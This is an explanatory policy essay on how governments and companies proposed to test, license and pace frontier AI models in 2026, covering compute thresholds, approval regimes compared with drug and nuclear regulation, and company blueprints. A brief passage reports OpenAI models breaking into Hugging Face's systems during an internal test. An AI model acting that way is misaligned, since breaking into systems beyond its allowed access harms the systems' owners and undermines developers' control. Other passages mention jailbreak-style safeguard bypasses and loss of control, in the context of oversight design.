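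*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind California's approach. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report presents SB 53 partly as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because it makes companies produce the information that a stricter law would need, but not as the final policy.

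How well this works depends on decisions that California is making now. According to the Carnegie report, these include which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail matters most for thresholds, because officials can't check a test result against a framework in which a company promises only to watch for "significant" help with weapons.

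Verification also needs people who understand the models, and companies compete to hire them. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The authors want the state to get better at evaluating models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

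### Washington: access, an order and a secret framework

The federal government started with voluntary testing. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements let officials evaluate models before and after release and do related research. Officials may find a danger and warn the company, but the agreements don't give them the power to block a model's release.

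By then Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had alarmed the White House. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, talked of an order that would allow models to be released only "after they've been proven safe", which would have been close to affirmative safety. The order President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. CGTN reports that an early draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, companies asked for 14, and the two sides settled on 30.

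*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance.

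Under the order, the government sets a capability threshold, but it covers only cyberattacks, and developers whose models cross it are only invited to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if a major developer declines, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days isn't long enough to find the danger.

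Ten days later, on 12 June, the government showed that it could stop a model without the order. It directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for anyone who wasn't a US national, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The company said officials were worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards, but it considered the problem minor and common to other companies' models.

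The government didn't publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says it most likely rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs an export licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power for chips bound for China, but never so broadly. On 30 June, after Anthropic had worked with officials on security, the department withdrew the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

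Officials had kept two frontier models off the market for 18 days without any published threshold. Other developers couldn't tell what had gone wrong or what would satisfy the department next time. Export law is also poorly suited to safety decisions, because it concerns foreigners' access and an American can misuse a model too. The episode probably made later cooperation less voluntary than it looked, because companies couldn't be sure what would happen if they refused. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to a cyber model the same month.

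The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They finished, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it in Washington on 4 August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

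Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, describe a leaked detail of the plan, an exemption for cheaper models with open weights. The exemption saves effort if those models are well behind the frontier, but if one turns out to be dangerous, the government will have skipped reviewing a model that nobody can recall because its weights are open. Open-source developers were also largely missing from the preview, which led Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, to argue that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules.

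The need to keep test questions secret doesn't explain why the procedure and the level of ability that triggers a review are also secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that research centres already under government contract should check the assessments. These centres have security clearance and take no money from AI developers.

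On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three.

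The accord gives officials no new powers. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Its auditors would examine whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company could pass every audit with a threshold that most people would think far too high. Even Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells such audits, sees a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

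Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A Senate draft from September would go further by letting the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws. In November the Carnegie paper still described the federal government as grappling with these questions and offered California's experience as evidence for a national policy.

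### Why do laws count operations?

A law about frontier models has to define which developers it covers, preferably before they have built anything dangerous. Developers can estimate training computation in advance with a rule of thumb, which multiplies the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) by the number of text fragments it learns from (tokens), and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens just passes the Californian threshold:

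6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶

A model a tenth that size, trained on the same text, would just pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Neither calculation requires a test or an expert's opinion, and a developer can't easily dispute the result. Large training runs are also expensive, so the threshold spares universities and small firms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives another reason to look at scale: more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed and that a law listing only known abilities would miss.

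The American figure comes from President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which has since been revoked. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold was sensible because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller scale, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

These laws share the weaknesses of compute as a measure of danger. When SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below the 10²⁶ threshold, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack or talk out of their safeguards than similar American models. Developers have also changed how they train models, according to Epoch AI. In one early case, teaching a model to reason through problems improved it a great deal but used less than a tenth as much computation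 as the main training run. A developer that relies on this method could stay under the threshold with a model more capable than some above it.

A fixed threshold also covers more developers every year. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed the American one. By then many of them will be far behind the frontier. The EU can move its threshold or designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must report every year on whether the state's definitions need updating.

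Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem with compute thresholds by testing for hacking ability directly, but this makes its coverage harder to check and predict. Outsiders can roughly estimate how much compute a company used, but they can't check a score on a classified test. A developer also doesn't know whether the order covers its model until the model exists and the NSA has examined it.

None of these laws uses the 10²⁶ compute threshold as a standard for release. A developer above it has to publish documents and report incidents, so including a harmless model adds some paperwork. In June 2026 Joshua Achiam, a researcher known for his work at OpenAI, called compute thresholds bad policy and blamed AI safety advocates for having offered no agreed standard for release. The 10²⁶ threshold would be bad policy if it were used as that standard. Heim's *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024)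 defends compute only as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues do.

Achiam's complaint about advocates is half right. They had offered standards well before June, but the illustrative limits given by Wasil and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues differ by a factor of 100, so legislators could not have got an agreed number from the field. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed also disagreed about whether exceeding a limit should block a release.

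The case for putting most of the blame on advocates is weaker. Companies have the test results and the records of how people use their models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have not said what yearly probability of catastrophe they would accept. A government could also choose a limit without waiting for everyone to agree, as nuclear regulators did. In June, however, it could not have shown that a particular biology model met the limit. Even the common thresholds that Anterola and colleagues proposed a month later had no numbers for biological weapons.

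## Would approval by a regulator settle the question better?

Under an approval system, a developer may not release a powerful model until a public body approves it. The developer no longer judges its own product, and its rivals face the same rule. By the end of 2026 Microsoft and Anthropic both wanted governments to be able to stop a dangerous release, while OpenAI had proposed compulsory government tests without the power to stop one. An agency would still need a way to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and most of the proposals leave that for later.

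### One model goes through an approval system

Imagine that a country now requires approval, and that the developer of the biology model wants to sell access to it. (Apart from the trigger, which is a real proposal, the details are invented.)

The law needs a trigger so that companies know whether they must apply. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. The biology model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations and its developer spends $2 billion on research, so it must apply. If the law had used California's figure of 10²⁶, the agency would not have reviewed the model.

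The law also needs a standard of evidence, which settles who has to prove what. Say that the agency tolerates a model that raises novices' success at a laboratory task by less than 10 percentage points. In the developer's trial, 10% of novices succeed without the model and 13% succeed with it. That looks like a comfortable pass, but the true effect could be larger than the 3 points observed, so the decision depends on the size of the trial:

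| Novices in each group | Likely range of the true effect (95% confidence) | If the developer must prove the rise is under 10 points | If the agency must prove it is over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 to +12 points | Refused | Released |
| 200 | −3 to +9 points | Approved | Released |

A developer that has to prove safety has a reason to run a large trial, but if the agency has to prove danger, the developer does better with a small trial, as it would under Amazon's criterion.

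The agency then checks the developer's work. It needs staff who can run the model themselves and skilled attackers who can try to get past the filters, because a developer that chose all the tests could leave out the ones that went badly.

If the law gives the agency 60 days to review a model, its testers may have tried only half of the attack methods on their list by day 60. A missed deadline could mean automatic release, a short extension, or no release until the agency finishes. Automatic release rewards a developer for applying when the agency is busy. With no deadline, officials could block a model by doing nothing.

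Here the agency takes a 30-day extension and finds an easily shared way past the filters. It refuses a public release but allows sales to vetted laboratories. The power to set conditions is useful because an agency that can only approve or refuse will sometimes approve a model it would rather restrict.

The developer appeals to a panel of judges and scientists. The panel can check whether the attack works and whether the law allows the conditions. It can't reconsider the 10-point limit, because the law set that limit before anyone applied. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal, so a developer that wins a slow appeal will still have lost sales.

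### Drugs and reactors

Drug approval and nuclear licensing both put the burden of proof on the applicant. A drug company has to show, normally through randomised trials, that its drug works and that the benefits outweigh the risks. A reactor operator has to show that the plant will adequately protect the public, and needs a licence before running it.

Both systems are slow. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (his essay, not Anthropic's proposals of the same title) that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline. Most of that time goes on trials, and the American regulator usually decides within about a year of receiving a full application. Licensing the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took nearly four years, from 2008 to 2012. If frontier models took seven years, OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model that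 struggled to stay coherent for a page, would be reaching the public about now.

Regulators can mistakenly approve something dangerous. In the late 1950s many countries allowed the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. The United States largely escaped because of Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration. At the time, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required proof that drugs work.

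Regulators can also hold back something useful, and this mistake is much harder to see. If a drug would save 5,000 lives a year (an invented figure), a needless six-month delay would lead to 2,500 deaths, but nobody could tell which patients the drug would have saved. Officials can therefore expect more blame for a bad approval than for a bad delay.

Nuclear regulators face the same imbalance. In 2011, a tsunami overwhelmed the Fukushima plant's defences, which Japanese regulators had accepted, and the resulting accident forced more than 100,000 people to leave their homes. When a regulator delays a safe reactor, a coal plant may run for longer, but nobody counts the deaths from its smoke against the regulator.

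### Where the comparison with AI fails

An approved drug keeps its chemical formula, while a company may update a hosted model every few weeks and its customers may connect new tools to it. An agency can't repeat a full review each time, so the law has to specify how much change requires a new one. The threshold should apply to the total change since the last version the agency approved. Otherwise, small updates could add up to a large change without a review.

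Drug regulators and companies also broadly agree on what a good trial looks like. There is no agreed trial design for frontier AI, even for biological weapons, where researchers have run trials with novices. For loss of control, nobody knows what the equivalent of a trial would be. Attackers also search for ways around a model's filters, whereas nothing in a patient's body deliberately works around a drug's safety features.

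The most serious difference is that a model can do harm before its developer applies for approval. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during an internal test, and an agency that reviewed only releases would have had no authority over that test.

Nuclear licensing is a better guide than drug approval for approving training runs, because a nuclear operator needs permission before loading the fuel. But an agency can't test a model before it has been trained, so it would have to judge a forecast of the model's abilities and inspect safeguards such as the security of the computers and the monitoring of the run. A licence to train would therefore depend mainly on safeguard thresholds, with capability tests following during training.

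### What companies and others proposed in 2026

OpenAI's blueprint from June would require the most capable models to be tested by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend protections but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause critique, Khan (2026) objects that publishing a warning doesn't prevent the release it warned about, and that liability doesn't undo a catastrophe.

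The deadline has the same weakness as the old American drug law. If CAISI could test 20 models a year and developers submitted 30, ten could be released untested. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. OpenAI says it chose this design to avoid a single institutional gatekeeper. There is a good case for that, but the test is then only advisory, because it can't stop a release.

Anthropic's framework, published the same month, would let the government "block or deter" the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. In his accompanying essay, Amodei compares this to a regulator's power to ground an unsafe aircraft. The framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Either a government agency or private testers that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide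 revenue and rise with repeated violations.

By November, Amodei wanted to go further. His second essay on pacing the frontier proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter article about the plan, that companies would have to assess a model when they start training it or using it internally, and that officials could block a training run as well as a release. A qualified agency would administer capability thresholds and block models whose safety and security had not kept up with their abilities. Amodei also considered capping the computing power used for research on self-improving AI, but he prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

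The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days in law, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14. The wait has little effect when progress is slow and a large effect when it is fast:

| Time to build each new model | Models per year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
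|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

If each model has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four successive models a year (365 ÷ 90), however fast they work. This is useful because nobody has to measure how much AI speeds up research. But the wait doesn't limit how much better each model is than the last, and a company could keep using its older models for research in the meantime. Somebody also has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, or a company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

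Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published on 8 December, calls for compulsory government tests of "frontier-defining" models before release. The proposed law would limit autonomous AI research, with stronger safeguards as people become less involved. It would also authorise officials in advance to impose conditions on other dangerous activities and eventually to restrict a developer's access to computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law*, reports that officials would be able to halt releases by mid-2027 and that companies would be banned from building AI to break encryption.

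Compliance with a ban of that kind can be partly measured, since a tester can check whether a model breaks a particular cipher. It's harder to determine what a company built a model for. A model trained to do advanced mathematics might also be able to break encryption, and a ban that depends on the developer's purpose wouldn't cover it. In its own summary, Microsoft is more tentative than the headlines and asks for an evidence-based conversation about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits.

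*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November, is unsigned, so readers can't tell whose interests it reflects. It proposes a common hazard scale for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Government scientists and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each one requires. The scale is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on laboratory biosafety levels. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check that the safeguards match the level.

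The scale resembles Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels, except that a company could not rewrite it. It would give officials a shared safeguard threshold, which none of the company policies provides. Deciding what puts a model on a given level is harder. Laboratories can usually look up the level for a known virus, but no such listing exists for a new model, so examiners would have to rely on the same uncertain tests that companies use. The framework gives the agencies six months to publish the levels, whereas American nuclear officials took ten years to get from a proposed limit on accidents to an official safety goal.

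| Proposal | Can officials stop a model? | What it fixes in advance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | No | A model may go out if the test is late | What counts as "severe risk" |
| Anthropic, June | Yes, they can block or deter its release | Which developers and models it covers | What counts as "significant risk" |
| Amodei, November | Yes, including during training | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps build its successor | The capability thresholds, which an agency would run |
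| Unsigned framework, November | It describes examiners and penalties, but no procedure for refusing a release | Six months to publish a hazard scale | The levels and their safeguards |
| Microsoft, December | Yes | Compulsory tests before release | The safety standards, which governments would set |

The numbers in these proposals mostly determine which companies the rules cover or how long those companies have to wait. The proposals describe how much danger is too much with words such as "significant", or leave that decision to an agency. Anthropic's 10²⁵ figure, for example, is measurable but does not affect whether a model passes.

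OpenAI has since moved towards limits of some kind. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, promised proposals on pacing frontier AI development. On 30 November two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only as they prove that their safeguards work. Parekh notes that their essay does not mention a role for government or a means of enforcement.

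None of these proposals is law. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that US senators were considering a "duty of care" in September, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That would put the burden of proof on developers, but "reasonable" is no easier to measure than "significant". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, though it would need President Trump's signature.

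### Would an agency decide better than a company?

A public agency has a better claim than a developer to decide which risks the public must bear. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that such decisions must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. It finds that Britain has neither defined an acceptable level of risk nor given anyone the power to halt a deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute is among the most respected testers in the world, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation.

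Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection to Amodei's first pacing essay. Even if Amodei is sincere, his company was winning the race he wanted to slow down, and a slowdown benefits whoever is ahead. This is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, though it doesn't make his proposals wrong. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, came close to agreeing when he wrote that the industry would not save itself (Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*).

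An agency can also bind every developer in its country at once, so a company that stops at the threshold needn't fear that a domestic rival will go past it. It may also have secret information, such as how many groups are planning attacks, which largely determines how much uplift is tolerable. But Khan warns that the security clearances and channels for passing such information to CAISI don't yet exist in usable form, and that building them may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

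Industry could capture the agency without bribing anyone. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it is testing, partly from measurements they supply. The law could look neutral while the companies determined what counted as dangerous. Microsoft also wants governments to build on industry's existing practices, though with officials keeping authority over the requirements. Some of this is unavoidable because most of the expertise is inside the companies. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them, and letting the public body make the final choice.

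The same shortage of expertise makes delay harder to justify. A review is worth its cost if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits that people lose while they wait. Let p be the share of models that are too dangerous to release, d the share of those that the testers catch, m the harm from releasing one, and c the cost of the delay. Leaving false alarms aside, the review is worthwhile when:

p × d × m > c

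If one model in twenty is dangerous and good testers catch 60% of the dangerous ones, then p × d is 0.03, and the review is worthwhile if a dangerous release is more than about 33 times as bad as the delay. If poor testers catch only 10%, it has to be more than 200 times as bad. A catastrophe may be far worse than that, but the public would have more reason to resent waiting just as long for much less protection.

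A draft House bill implies funding for CAISI of roughly $100 million a year. Khan thinks the cost of computing is less of a problem than the cost of staff, since the agency would be competing with AI companies for the same few specialists. It could hardly avoid recruiting from those companies, so it would need rules about conflicts of interest and about staff who plan to go back. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so the agency could probably do the tests itself, which might be quicker than creating a new industry of certified private testers.

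Officials could also misuse the power to refuse. A government might hold up a model because its developer had criticised the president, or approve a rival's model as a favour. The secret order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June shows how little a company can do when officials don't publish their reasons. Amodei wants to limit the power to a few named risks and to require a defined procedure. If there were also a measurable threshold, a company whose model was clearly below it could show a court that the refusal had some other motive.

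A national agency has the least control over developers abroad. The British committee notes that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could forbid a foreign company to sell access there, and the company would probably comply if it valued the market. But if a developer in another country publishes a model's weights, British users can download them whatever the agency decides, and an attacker elsewhere could cause an epidemic that reaches Britain.

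Even in Britain, the agency could judge an open-weight model only once, because its release can't be undone. The committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap in British law. Microsoft's proposals would help a little with foreign developers by requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, but this wouldn't cover developers with their own chips. The committee is gathering evidence on an international convention on AI safety, which Britain could promote when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

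### An agency without a threshold

Suppose the law requires an agency to refuse any model that poses a "significant risk" of catastrophe. Its staff estimate that the biology model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills over 1,000 people. One official thinks a risk becomes significant at 1 in 1,000 and would approve the model. Another thinks it becomes significant at 1 in 100,000 and would refuse it. Both officials accept the staff's estimate, and both are following the law.

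Approval by a regulator relies on expert judgement, as AI companies' own decisions already do. Having officials make the judgement is an improvement, since they don't profit from a release and may have to give reasons in public. But a developer still can't work out beforehand what would stop its model, and outsiders can't tell whether the agency has become more lenient since its last decision. Appeals are also weaker, because judges can ask whether officials followed the procedure and considered the evidence, but have no limit to compare the result with.

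Drug regulators also use judgement, and they have no single number for how many side effects are acceptable. They manage because they have strict rules about evidence, so companies know what kind of trial to run, and because thousands of past decisions show roughly what the regulator will accept. Nuclear regulators have safety goals and methods for estimating accidents. An AI agency would start without an agreed trial or a stated limit on risk, and it would have few precedents to learn from because there are only a handful of developers.

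Agencies have a good reason not to write test scores into law. Formal rules in the United States normally require public consultation and a reasoned basis for each change, which protects against regulatory capture but takes time. The leading models score 93% on Cybench, which suggests that a threshold on a hacking test could be useless by the time it took effect. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by setting the tolerated risk and the burden of proof in law and letting the agency change the tests more often, provided that it publishes each change before the next model arrives.

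The agency would also need some discretion to deal with unforeseen dangers. If it could delay a model's deployment for perhaps 30 days, and had to publish its reasons, officials could respond to such dangers without being free to refuse approval for any reason they liked.
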